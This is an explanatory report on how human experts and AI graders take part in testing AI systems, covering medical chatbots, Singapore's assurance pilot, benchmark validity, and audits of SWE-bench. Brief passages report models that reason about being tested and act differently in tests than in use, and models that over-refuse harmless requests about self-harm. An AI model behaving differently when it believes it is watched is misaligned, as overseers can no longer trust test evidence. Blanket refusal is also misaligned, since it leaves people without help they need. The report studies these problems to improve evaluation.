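# Human experts in the testing of AI systems: where their judgement is needed, and whether AI can replace it

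## What happens when an AI system is tested, and what do people do in it?

Testing, or evaluating, an AI system means giving it tasks or situations and scoring what it does. Companies that develop AI test their models before release. Organisations test products built on these models when they want to use them, and independent evaluators test both models and products. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of it, or applications built on them. Tests provide part of the evidence for assurance, the wider work of establishing whether a system is fit for its use.

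Experts such as physicians, lawyers and biologists have long helped test AI systems. They write the questions, decide which answers are correct and grade the systems' responses. Language models can now do some of this work, and how far they can replace the experts depends on the step of the test.

Official guides divide testing into different steps but put them in much the same order. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has three steps: identify the risks, test for them, and assess the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), goes from setting objectives to running the test, then to analysing and reporting the results.

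A team in Singapore built and tested Med-Pal, a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines, and published the details in *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot* (Elangovan, Ong and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small model further on 1,100 questions and answers about 110 commonly prescribed medicines. Med-Pal is a good example of how a test works, but it is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so its scores don't show what AI can do now.

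### From a risk to a decision

Before anyone writes a test question, someone has to identify what could go wrong and which decision depends on the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts with the decision maker, and with whether that person will rely on the test alone or experts will study the results first. In its example, an official fears that software developers employed at critical infrastructure might use AI to attack it. This threat rules out some test tasks, because an insider hardly needs help to research the target from public sources. An insider might, however, need help to move undetected between computers inside the network.

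IMDA does the same for a medical chatbot that advises on how urgently a patient needs care. The main risks are wrong advice and worse care for some groups of people. IMDA is less concerned about data leaks in this example because only staff use the chatbot. A chatbot open to the public would need a new assessment.

"Wrong advice" is still too vague to measure. The testers have to define the quality they want to measure, called the measurement construct, and then ask how well the test captures it, which is the test's construct validity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators, asks testers to write down what their definition leaves out and to measure the components of the quality separately (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The Med-Pal team chose five components: safety, clinical accuracy, freedom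 from bias, reproducibility and ease of understanding.

Defining a test also includes choosing its range of topics. *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems* spreads its 20 medication consultation questions over ten topics, including dosage, interactions, storage and use in special populations. The range matters because a chatbot can do well on one topic and poorly on another. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a test with questions from Thailand, ChatGPT correctly answered every question about general product information and adverse effects, but all three chatbots did poorly on medicines for children and on herbal supplements. A test with many questions on the easier topics would have given a misleadingly high average.

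The next part of a test is the metric, the rule that turns the outputs into a number. Designing it involves deciding which mistakes matter. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built on real patients' questions, gives half a point to an answer whose only fault is omitting a warning the physician included. It gives nothing to an answer that is dangerously less urgent than the physician's advice, or to one so alarming that it sends the patient to emergency care unnecessarily. A health service might well think one of these last two errors worse than the other. *FDARxBench* (2026), which draws on official US drug labels, separates "incorrect" from "not attempted", so that a chatbot that declines to answer can be told apart from one that misinforms.

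Testers face a similar choice when they repeat a question, since a language model may answer it differently each time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and distinguishes how often at least one of several trials succeeds from how often all of them do. If each trial has an independent 75% chance of success, the chance that three in a row succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. The 98% may matter more to a programmer who can try several solutions, while a patient who asks once and acts on the reply needs the consistency that the 42% measures.

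The testers can now write the tasks and the answer key, which contains the reference answers or checking programs used to determine whether an output is correct. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and IMDA compares it to an exam. For *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), a prescription-review benchmark, four experienced pharmacists independently checked each item against its reference answer, then discussed and resolved their differences. Anthropic's rule is that two domain experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. If they do not, the task needs more work.

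To run the test, engineers place the model in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Med-Pal's team instructed it to write clearly and concisely for laypeople, set a low "temperature", which makes a model's wording less random, and capped the length of its replies. Settings like these affect the score, so a careful tester records them along with the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did.

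The system's answers are then graded. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but a person or an AI grader, a language model that scores another system's outputs, has to mark free text. *FDARxBench* uses an AI grader and checks it against human verdicts. In Med-Pal's final test, eight physicians, pharmacists and nurses graded the answers on a three-point scale for each of the five qualities. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.111, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that graders may need clearer guidelines, and Anthropic's two-expert rule would suggest the same.

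A test score can be hard to interpret, as the Med-Pal paper shows. Its abstract reports that 71.9% of answers were high-quality on a separate set of test questions, but according to the results section, that figure comes from an earlier round in which one pharmacist graded the answers to 231 questions. For the 35 final test questions, the results section gives 50.6% in one place and 43.9% in another, compared with 65.7% for a rival model, Meerkat. Elangovan and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions. That may be right, but the graders also changed, from one pharmacist to a panel of eight, and the published figures cannot separate the two effects. Chance also matters, because with 35 questions the 95% margin of error is up to about 17 percentage points either way.

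Somebody must then decide whether to release the system, repair it and test it again, restrict it, or drop it. A pass mark helps with this decision only if it is set before the test. Gekker and colleagues want the threshold agreed at the design stage, because people who already know the result will argue about where it should be. If a hospital had required 90% good answers, for example, Med-Pal would have failed on any of the published figures. Without a threshold set in advance, somebody could describe 50% as promising.

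### Who knows what

Three kinds of knowledge go into these steps, and they seldom sit in one head.

Domain experts, here pharmacists and physicians, know what patients ask, which questions have no safe short answer, and which omissions could put someone in hospital. A statistician reading a fluent answer about two medicines could not tell that it leaves out the interaction between them. IMDA therefore advises testers to involve domain experts in writing the tasks for medical and legal applications.

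Measurement specialists know how to design a test and what conclusions its result can support. They would ask, for instance, whether graders can tell who wrote an answer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared an early version of ChatGPT with physicians on 70 real queries about drug treatment, and three evaluators graded the answers without knowing who wrote them. Specialists also use statistical models. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed one that estimates how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, and NIST illustrates it with results from 22 language models.

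Deciding how many questions a test needs takes statistical expertise, because intuition is a poor guide. IMDA suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, which is reasonable for common faults. For rare ones, it estimates in its guide that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That estimate is too low, because if failures occur independently, 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing even one, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. Expertise in the subject being tested, such as pharmacy, would not have revealed the error.

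The people who answer for the final decision may be a hospital's management, a company's executives or a regulator. They know what the system is for, what the law requires of them, what the alternatives are and how much error they are prepared to defend in public. A pharmacist can tell them that an answer is dangerous, and a statistician can estimate how often such answers will occur, but they must judge for themselves whether a service that helps thousands of patients and misleads a few is acceptable.

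In practice the roles overlap, and small teams often have no choice about this. A principal pharmacist on the Med-Pal team picked the 35 test questions from patient forums. She was a domain expert doing a measurement task, sampling, for a system her own team had built. The two roles still require different knowledge, because experience as a pharmacist doesn't teach someone how to draw a sample.

### What people oversee, and what exactly they test

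People usually think of human oversight as a person watching a system at work. Elangovan and colleagues propose something similar for the chatbot Med-Pal, with clinicians reviewing its answers before patients see them. Experts can also oversee the testing of a system by checking the questions, the answer key, the running of the test, the grading and the conclusions. A clinician who misses a bad answer in use may harm one patient, but an expert who misses a fault in the answer key may distort the evidence for every patient the system later serves. That fault may go unnoticed because the resulting score would look normal.

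The two kinds of oversight still affect each other. IMDA says that meaningful human review during use makes harm less likely, which can justify less extensive testing. It also warns that reviewers who face too many outputs get tired or start to trust the machine. A hospital that accepts a weaker test result because "a pharmacist will check" should therefore ask how many answers that pharmacist will check in an hour. Monitoring the system in use also informs testing, because it brings up questions that no tester thought of, though Anthropic points out that live data don't come with correct answers to check against.

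Tests also differ in whether they cover a language model alone or a whole application, which adds instructions, input and output filters, and often a collection of documents that the model draws on. Med-Pal, for example, combines a further-trained model with filters that block topics such as recreational drug use. Testing only the model would show how well it answers questions about medicines, but not whether the filters also block legitimate questions about overdoses.

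IMDA recommends testing the whole application as a user would encounter it, and then testing its parts. Testing the parts can reveal faults that a correct answer hides. For example, an application can retrieve irrelevant documents and still answer correctly, but it may answer wrongly the next time. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from a model to a system, and then to several interacting systems, adds sources of variation to the results. Testing an application therefore gives results that are harder to interpret than those from testing a model alone, though they are closer to what matters to patients.

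### Three meanings of "experts are needed"

Nearly everyone who writes about testing agrees that it needs human experts. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants in a Singapore pilot found these experts critical at every stage. But the claim that testing needs experts can mean three things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

It can mean that experts are needed to do the step because no AI system does it as well today. This claim about ability goes out of date. All three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* preferred the physicians' answers to the chatbot's, but the chatbot ran on ChatGPT 3.5 and the queries dated from 2023, so the result doesn't show how a 2026 model would compare. Anyone who defends expert work on this basis has to repeat the comparison as models improve, and accept the outcome.

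It can also mean that experts are needed to check the step. An AI may do the work, perhaps better than most people, but nobody can know that without comparing a sample of its work with human verdicts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for such a comparison wherever software does the scoring. IMDA writes that AI graders should supplement experts and not replace them, because such graders can be inconsistent and biased, for instance towards longer answers. Its remedy is to have experts test a smaller sample. These reasons support checking, but they don't settle how large the sample must be once a grader has a good record. The check is also only as good as the experts' agreement with each other, so a panel with a kappa of 0.111 is a poor standard for judging an AI grader.

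Finally, it can mean that a person must be accountable for the step, however capable the AI is. Some steps are choices of value, such as whether to penalise a chatbot as heavily for needless alarm as for false reassurance. Others, such as the decision to release a system, carry responsibility. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes Singapore's framework for AI agents as holding humans ultimately accountable. Better models alone do not weaken this argument, because it does not depend on AI lacking skill. The argument also does not show that the accountable person must be a domain expert. The head of a hospital can be accountable for a pass mark without being able to grade the answers, although she will need someone to explain which errors that mark would let through.

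One step can need people in more than one of these senses. In the medicines test, an AI grader might apply the scoring rule well enough that pharmacists only have to check a sample. Somebody would still have to take responsibility for the rule, including how many points an answer should lose for a missing warning.

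## Who decides what a test should measure?

A scoring rule that takes off half a point for a missing warning reflects an earlier decision that the test should measure safety as well as factual accuracy. Someone has to decide what to measure before anyone can write the tasks, and that decision limits what the result can show. If a hospital tests its chatbot only for accuracy, a high score is no evidence that the chatbot serves patients of different backgrounds equally well, even if the graders work carefully.

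Several parties usually share the decision. The organisation that wants to use the system names the risks it worries about, testers look for something they can count, and domain experts judge whether that count measures what matters in their field. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot documented this process for 17 real products.

### Seventeen applications in Singapore

IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed applications built on language models with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these 33 organisations were Singaporean, and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan, the UK and the US. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport's virtual concierge, a bank's program for drafting emails to wealthy clients and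 a public service for checking suspected scams. All but one were already in use, seven of them only in a trial version or with a limited group. Twelve served staff and five served customers or the public. The pilot's rules required an outside party to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

Each organisation began by naming the risks that mattered most to it. Organisations named inaccurate or incomplete output for 15 applications, more than any other risk. They named unsafe content for nine applications, and breaches of the rules that govern a particular use, such as financial regulation, also for nine. Damage to reputation and unfair bias came up for five each, security and improper disclosure of data for three each, and a lack of openness towards users for one. The pilot was short, so the teams tested only some of these risks.

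The same risk, "unsafe content", could mean different things to two organisations. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about content that would offend Malaysian religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. Synapxe, whose chatbot answers health questions, worried about content that could harm someone's wellbeing, for instance on alcohol or mental health. The firm AIDX tested both chatbots. It ran general safety benchmarks on Synapxe's but created attacks specific to Malaysia for Fourtitude's.

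Testers used ready-made benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications. Such benchmarks suit risks that are similar across applications, like toxic language or insecure code. They can't show whether an application answers correctly from a company's internal documents, because no published benchmark contains the right answers.

Once the teams had chosen a risk, they needed a metric for it. MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, chose ratios that compare outcomes by sex, by race and by the two combined. Changi Airport worried that its concierge would turn away travellers with legitimate questions, so its testers measured the share of refused requests that the concierge should have answered. Measuring this requires someone who knows what the concierge is for, because a refusal to recommend a hotel in the city could be a fault or what the airport wants.

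Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris calls running tests and computing numbers "the easy part"; knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them is harder. The AI Verify Foundation gives several reasons why participants found this hard. Published lists of AI risks are long and change quickly, and even technical experts struggle to see which entries apply to a given product. Many of the applications did work that nobody had tried to automate before, so there were few precedents for a good or bad outcome. Most of the output was free text, and it is harder to specify what makes a summary good than what makes a number correct.

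Participants narrowed the list of risks in two ways. Some, such as the bank Standard Chartered with its tester PwC, started from a comprehensive risk framework and rated each entry for the product being tested. Others, such as Changi Airport, started from what mattered to the organisation and the people its product affects, without consulting a framework. According to the foundation, using a framework is more reassuring where a regulator is watching, while the second approach is often faster, but the organisation may have to justify its decisions afterwards.

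The foundation assigns five tasks to domain experts:

- narrowing down the risks that matter for the particular use;
- helping to choose or refine the metrics;
- annotating test data, or writing the "seed" scenarios from which software generates more;
- reviewing and correcting automated graders;
- interpreting the results and deciding what to fix.

Many of the tests took the organisation and its tester 50 to 100 hours together, over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Deciding what and how to test took so much of the time that most testers ran only a few hundred cases, although two firms ran tens of thousands or more. The foundation doesn't break the hours down by profession, so a hospital can't use its figures to work out how much of a doctor's time to set aside.

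The most common obstacle was test data. In 13 of the 17 cases, participants had trouble finding or generating data that was realistic and also covered rare situations and deliberate attacks. Technical access to the application and confidentiality each caused difficulty in five cases. Four testers could not see enough of the application's intermediate steps, and three struggled to get the same result twice.

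Access to domain experts was an obstacle in only four cases, but the foundation also writes that organisations underestimate how much they will ask of their experts, and that people without a technical background often lack usable tools for taking part. A test with a few hundred cases requires little work from experts, so access may be an obstacle more often in larger tests. The shortage of data is also partly a shortage of experts, because old records often become usable only after someone with the right knowledge has annotated them.

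Human reviewers and AI graders were the two most common ways of scoring. In the text of the foundation's report, 14 applications used AI graders and 13 used human reviewers, but the two totals are reversed in its table. Either way, at least ten of the 17 tests must have used both. One reason for combining them was to check the AI graders against people.

### A good summary with the wrong number of polyps

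The pilot's clearest example of what a domain expert adds comes from Changi General Hospital. The hospital's application reads the report of a patient's colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, and the laboratory's report on the tissue. It summarises the key facts and recommends follow-up under the guidelines of the USMTF, a task force of American medical societies. The hospital worried most that the application would get a fact or a recommendation wrong for an individual patient.

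The hospital began by having a medical expert prepare the correct facts and recommendation, then having an AI grader score how well the application's summary matched them. But a standard metric for summaries may give every key claim in the source the same weight.

Suppose the two reports contain ten key facts, including the date, the quality of the bowel preparation and the number of polyps. The application gets nine facts right but reports two polyps where the doctor found six. If every fact counts equally, the summary scores 90%. But patients with more polyps generally need their next colonoscopy sooner, so this error could delay it by years. The AI Verify Foundation calls such a fact a potential "deal-breaker", meaning that getting it wrong invalidates the whole score.

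A statistician might well notice that equal weighting is an assumption, but would need a doctor to explain which fact makes it a bad one. The testers can then simply add a rule that any summary with the wrong number of polyps fails, and software can apply the rule to every later summary. An hour of a doctor's time may therefore be more useful for defining the metric than for grading individual summaries.

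The tester, a consulting company called SoftServe, also looked inside the application. As AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes, it built on the hospital's earlier work with an open-source testing toolkit and split the evaluation into the extraction of facts and the recommendation. This added two checks to the score for the finished summary:

- A fact check compares the key facts that the model extracted with the expert's version of those facts.
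- A guideline check works out which recommendation the key facts imply. It uses the decision tree behind the guideline, a fixed series of rules that leads from the findings to a recommendation.

These checks help a tester locate the source of an error. If the application correctly extracts six polyps but recommends an examination that is too late, the fact check passes and the fault lies in how the application uses the guideline. If it extracts only two polyps and makes the recommendation that would be right for two, the fault lies in the extraction. The application may also report a slightly wrong number that happens to lead to the same recommendation as the correct one. A test of the recommendation alone would miss this fault, and the same kind of mistake could change the advice for the next patient.

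Both checks run as ordinary Python scripts, so they reduce the hospital's dependence on an AI grader. They work because the guideline amounts to a set of explicit rules. For a tool that summarises psychotherapy sessions, there would be no such decision tree to run. The foundation says such checks take more effort and best suit high-stakes uses.

Experts were still involved. The hospital designated a medical practitioner to work with the testers, and its historical records needed new annotations before software could use them as an answer key. But once the expert's knowledge was in the test's facts and rules, a script could do the comparing.

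### One name, two metrics

A metric can also mislead when its name does not make clear what it measures. Testers often use a metric called "faithfulness" to compare an application's output with the documents it drew on. The AI Verify Foundation warns that this can mean either that the documents support the output or only that they do not contradict it.

In an invented example, a colonoscopy report states that the doctor found three polyps and removed them all. The application's summary includes the sentence "The patient has no family history of bowel cancer," but the report doesn't mention the patient's family. The sentence passes if faithfulness only requires that the summary not contradict the report, but fails if the report must support every claim. If the summary has five sentences and the other four restate the report, it scores 100% under the looser definition and 80% under the stricter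 one.

A doctor would insist on the stricter definition here, because family history can affect when a patient should be examined again. The looser one may be better for an airport's concierge chatbot. If it wishes a traveller a pleasant flight, no document supports the sentence, but nobody would want to count that as a fault. The right definition depends on what the application is for, so an engineer who picks "faithfulness" from a software library by its name may pick the wrong one without noticing.

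For this reason the foundation wants a domain expert to review and approve the definition of a metric and the way the testers implement it. If an AI grader applies the metric, the implementation includes the grader's instructions, which a doctor can read and criticise without knowing how to program. In the foundation's report, Shahul E.S., co-founder of the testing company Ragas, recommends that teams pick one to three qualities for each kind of answer and decide whether a pass or fail, a number or a ranking best fits each quality. A pass or fail suits a quality with a clear boundary, and a ranking suits one where people find it easier to compare two answers than to score either of them.

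### How far the pilot's evidence goes

In an article published by Singapore's Economic Development Board, Shameek Kundu of the foundation says testing still needs experts because today's AI is not good enough "for us to blindly trust", though it may improve.

The pilot provides little evidence on that point. IMDA and the foundation deliberately did not seek access to the test results, so they cannot say whether the tests with more expert involvement found more faults. No one ran the same test both with and without experts, so the pilot shows only what practitioners do and what they believe helps. A study could make this comparison by, for example, planting faults in a medical application, giving it to one team with a doctor and one without, and counting the faults each team finds.

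Many contributors also have a commercial interest, because they sell testing services and gain when customers believe that testing is difficult. They may still be right about experts, and several of them sell automated tools, which gives them some reason to play down the need for human work. PwC, for instance, has developed its own toolkits around AI graders but still wants human experts to test a smaller sample. Its view on this point deserves somewhat more weight than that of a firm that hires out experts.

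The pilot also left the choice of risks to the organisations that use the applications. They know their products and customers, but may prefer not to look for certain faults. An outside tester can do little about this if the client sets the scope. Evaluators of the large AI companies have similar difficulties. NPR describes an imbalance of power between these companies and the outsiders who assess them, and possible conflicts of interest. A domain expert paid by the client knows enough to object to a badly chosen metric, but may not be free to do so.

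### Construct validity

The polyp count and the two kinds of faithfulness are both problems of construct validity. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. "Reasoning" and "safety" in a language model can't be observed directly either.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the quality being measured, so a test of medication advice that leaves out children's doses would lack it. Ecological validity depends on how closely the tasks resemble real use, and predictive validity on whether the score forecasts later performance. A test lacks discriminant validity when its score reflects something other than the intended quality, as when a model fails a biology test because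 it doesn't put its answers in the required format.

Bean and colleagues studied how well published benchmarks meet these standards. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 at three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 at the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened them and left 522. Human reviewers then removed unsuitable articles. Finally, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks, each working on articles from their own area. They all used the same questionnaire, which covered what a benchmark is meant to measure, its tasks, its metric and the claims its creators base on the scores.

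Almost every article had a weakness in at least one of these areas. The table gives the most important ones.

| Weakness | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No estimate of uncertainty and no statistical test | 84.0% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 46.6% |
| Some tasks taken from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Only artificial tasks, made up for the test | 28.5% |
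| No definition of the quality being measured | 21.8% |
| Tasks chosen only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |

A further 27.0% of the benchmarks chose their tasks partly for convenience, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Even a benchmark that defines its subject may measure something contested. Among the articles that defined their subject, 47.8% dealt with a subject that has several competing definitions or no clear definition. (The counts in the article's appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, put the share slightly above half.) Two benchmarks of "harmlessness", for example, can rank the same models differently without a mistake in either, because their creators mean different things by the word.

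Convenient tasks can distort a result in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will perform with large numbers, which language models handle less well.

The article ends with eight recommendations. Creators of a benchmark should:

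1. define the quality, state what the definition leaves out and measure its components separately;
2. control for other abilities that affect the score, such as following a format;
3. choose tasks that represent the whole range of possible tasks;
4. explain the strengths and weaknesses of any older data they reuse;
5. check whether the questions have leaked into the models' training data, and keep some questions secret;
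6. report the uncertainty of the scores and use statistics to compare models;
7. study the errors to see whether they come from a lack of the quality or from something else;
8. justify why the tasks and the metric are a good measure of the quality.

In a pharmacy benchmark, a measurement specialist could carry out the fifth and sixth recommendations alone, while the first and third would need a pharmacist. Studying errors needs both, because the pharmacist can see that an answer is dangerously wrong, and the specialist can find out whether such answers cluster in the longest questions, for example.

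Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems. Its creators' claim that it also probes reasoning has less support, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that some models had seen the originals in training. A high score is therefore better evidence of a model's ability to solve school mathematics problems than of its general ability to reason.

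Two questions would catch many such overstatements: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Steph Batalis (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats safety tests as scientific experiments and proposes asking both questions of each one. A CSET explainer draws one distinction that these questions lead to. A test may show that a model can provide certain information, but finding out whether that information would help someone with bad intentions requires a different test.

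The review has limits. Its 29 reviewers were experts in language processing and machine learning, so they could tell when a medical benchmark lacked a definition but were less able to tell when its definition was medically poor. Most articles had a single main reviewer. On the 46 articles that two people reviewed, their agreement, corrected for chance, was moderate (0.524, where 1 is complete agreement), so the percentages above are best read as approximate. The review covered only leading conferences, so it missed benchmarks from specialist journals and many that companies release without peer review. It examined how people build and describe benchmarks, but not whether benchmarks that follow good practice predict real performance better.

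OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a check of this last kind, comparing how often models respected warnings in OpenAI's tests and in real use. Models that often "metagame", meaning that they reason about the test and what it is meant to measure, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Even so, models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. The scores were therefore somewhat useful for comparing models, but the rate of misbehaviour in the tests was a poor estimate of the rate in real use. OpenAI was studying its own tests and models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

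### Why refusals are a poor measure of safety

Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to what it is able to do. The guide explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. The claim fails if those tests measure the wrong thing.

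Its main example is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Caroline Ryan, reports the company's objection to this metric, which is easy to compute and seems a natural measure of safety. A model that refused every question about suicide or self-harm would score very well, but it would leave a desperate person without support and would not point them to anyone who could help. The company argues that a bare refusal to someone in crisis is already a failure.

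Refusal rate can be a very misleading measure of safety. In a hypothetical test of 100 messages, 40 are requests for a method of self-harm and 60 are requests for support or for information about how to help a friend. One model refuses all 100. Another refuses 38 of the 40 requests for a method and 3 of the 60 harmless ones. The first model's refusal rate is 100% and the second's is 41%, so anyone who equates refusal with safety will prefer the first, even though it didn't answer 60 people who needed a reply.

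Measuring two kinds of failure separately is more informative. Anthropic's guidance for grant applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, calls them harmful compliance and over-refusal. In the example, the model that refuses everything has 0% harmful compliance and 100% over-refusal. The other model has 5% of each, since it gave in to 2 of the 40 requests for a method and refused 3 of the 60 harmless messages.

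A person who asks for a method of self-harm may be in danger, but these two numbers don't distinguish a curt refusal from a kind one that gives the number of a crisis line. The test also has to measure the quality of the response, which requires someone who knows what a good response to a suicidal person looks like.

A benchmark from the company mpathic shows that the choice of what to measure can affect which model ranks first. Clinicians designed it to assess how well models recognise risk and support the user, as well as whether they avoid harm. In the suicide-risk test, according to mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for safety and clinical helpfulness. All the models did worse in conversations about eating disorders, where they missed subtle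 signs of a crisis. These findings come from a press release by a company that sells clinical expertise to AI developers, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The results are better evidence that the choice of metric matters than of how any current chatbot behaves.

Testers must also decide whether to grade single answers or whole conversations. People often extract harmful information step by step, and a model that handles the first message well may fail at the fifth. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic's guide, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore fails a model if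 it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation.

Even a test that uses realistic conversations may measure something narrower than it seems to. In one of its tests on self-harm, Anthropic takes real conversations that users have shared, in which an older model sometimes responded poorly, and has a newer model continue them from the middle. Anthropic states that this measures whether a model can recover from earlier mistakes. It does not measure how likely the model is to respond well from the start, which is what most people would want to know before using a chatbot. Someone who saw only the score could easily confuse the two.

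Anthropic recommends that domain experts and measurement specialists design safety tests together. In Ryan's summary, the domain experts identify realistic risks and establish what an appropriate response would be, and the measurement specialists help determine how to sample and score the responses. Which experts a team needs depends on the risk, and Business Standard mentions psychologists, biologists and political scientists. In its guidance on wellbeing, Anthropic recommends clinical experts especially for cases near the border between pass and fail. It also points out that slang, cultural norms and the available crisis services differ between regions, so a psychologist from one country may not be the right expert for another.

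Anthropic offers this as advice from its own experience and has not published a comparison between tests built by mixed teams and tests built by engineers alone. Its case against refusal rates doesn't depend on such a comparison, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score and still behave badly. An engineer could work that out without clinical training. Clinical knowledge is harder to replace at the next step, when the team has to write down what a model should tell someone who says she wants to die.

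Members of mixed teams can also disagree about how to score a response. A clinician may feel that it is partly right in a way that no simple score can express, while a measurement specialist wants categories that two graders would apply in the same way. Anthropic suggests splitting the judgement into several qualities and scoring each as a pass or a fail. A team could ask separately whether the response recognised the danger, whether it avoided harmful detail and whether it pointed to human help. The clinicians would then have to decide whether a response that meets only two of these criteria should pass.

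## How often are expert-written tasks and answer keys wrong, and who finds the errors?

A mistake in a benchmark's answer key affects the score of every system that takes the test. Since 2024, researchers have re-examined several well-known benchmarks and found faults that earlier expert checks had missed. In one case, 42% of the problems had such faults. OpenAI has examined one family of programming benchmarks, SWE-bench, three times.

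### How a hidden test decides whether a fix is correct

The tasks in SWE-bench come from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Each task consists of a report of a fault in a program and the code as it stood before a programmer repaired it. The AI system has to edit the code to fix the fault.

Small programs called unit tests then run the edited software and check what it does. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of these tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed. The second passes both before and after the original repair, so a failure there means the edit has broken something else. The system has to pass every test in both sets without seeing them.

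These tests are the answer key, but programmers wrote them to check one particular repair whose details they already knew. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the report describes a function that ignores a setting called "copy". After a discussion that the AI system cannot read, the programmers decided to declare the setting obsolete and warn anyone who used it. The hidden test requires that warning in their exact words. A system would fail if it made the setting work, which is a sensible response to the report, or if it worded the warning differently.

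In 2024 OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the problems for such faults. The developers all knew Python, the language of the tasks, and had to pass a trial first, but they were not necessarily experts in the particular software. Three of them separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove the problem.

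The developers found vague descriptions in 38.3% of the problems and unfair tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% for these or other faults, chose 500 of the rest and published them as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original benchmark. The new set contained more easy problems, which explains some of the rise. But AI systems also did better when OpenAI compared problems of similar difficulty, so the faulty problems had made them look less capable than they were.

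### What the strict screening missed

OpenAI let any one of three reviewers remove a problem. It accepted losing some good problems to be more confident in the rest, but many faulty ones still got through.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in at least 59.4% (82) of the 138 benchmark problems it examined. By early 2026 the best score on the benchmark had risen only six points in half a year, to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the problems. It selected problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault that an engineer reported.

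The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details of one particular solution. In a problem from the code checker pylint, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one repair to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate faults, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the AI system covers only one. Another 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but its breakdown clearly supports this only for the first two groups, which make up 54.3%.

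The 59.4% applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited, which were ones a model often failed. Faulty problems were bound to be common among them, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500. The true share is probably higher, since nobody audited the other 362. The audit was unlikely to find tests that accept a wrong repair, because models tend to pass those.

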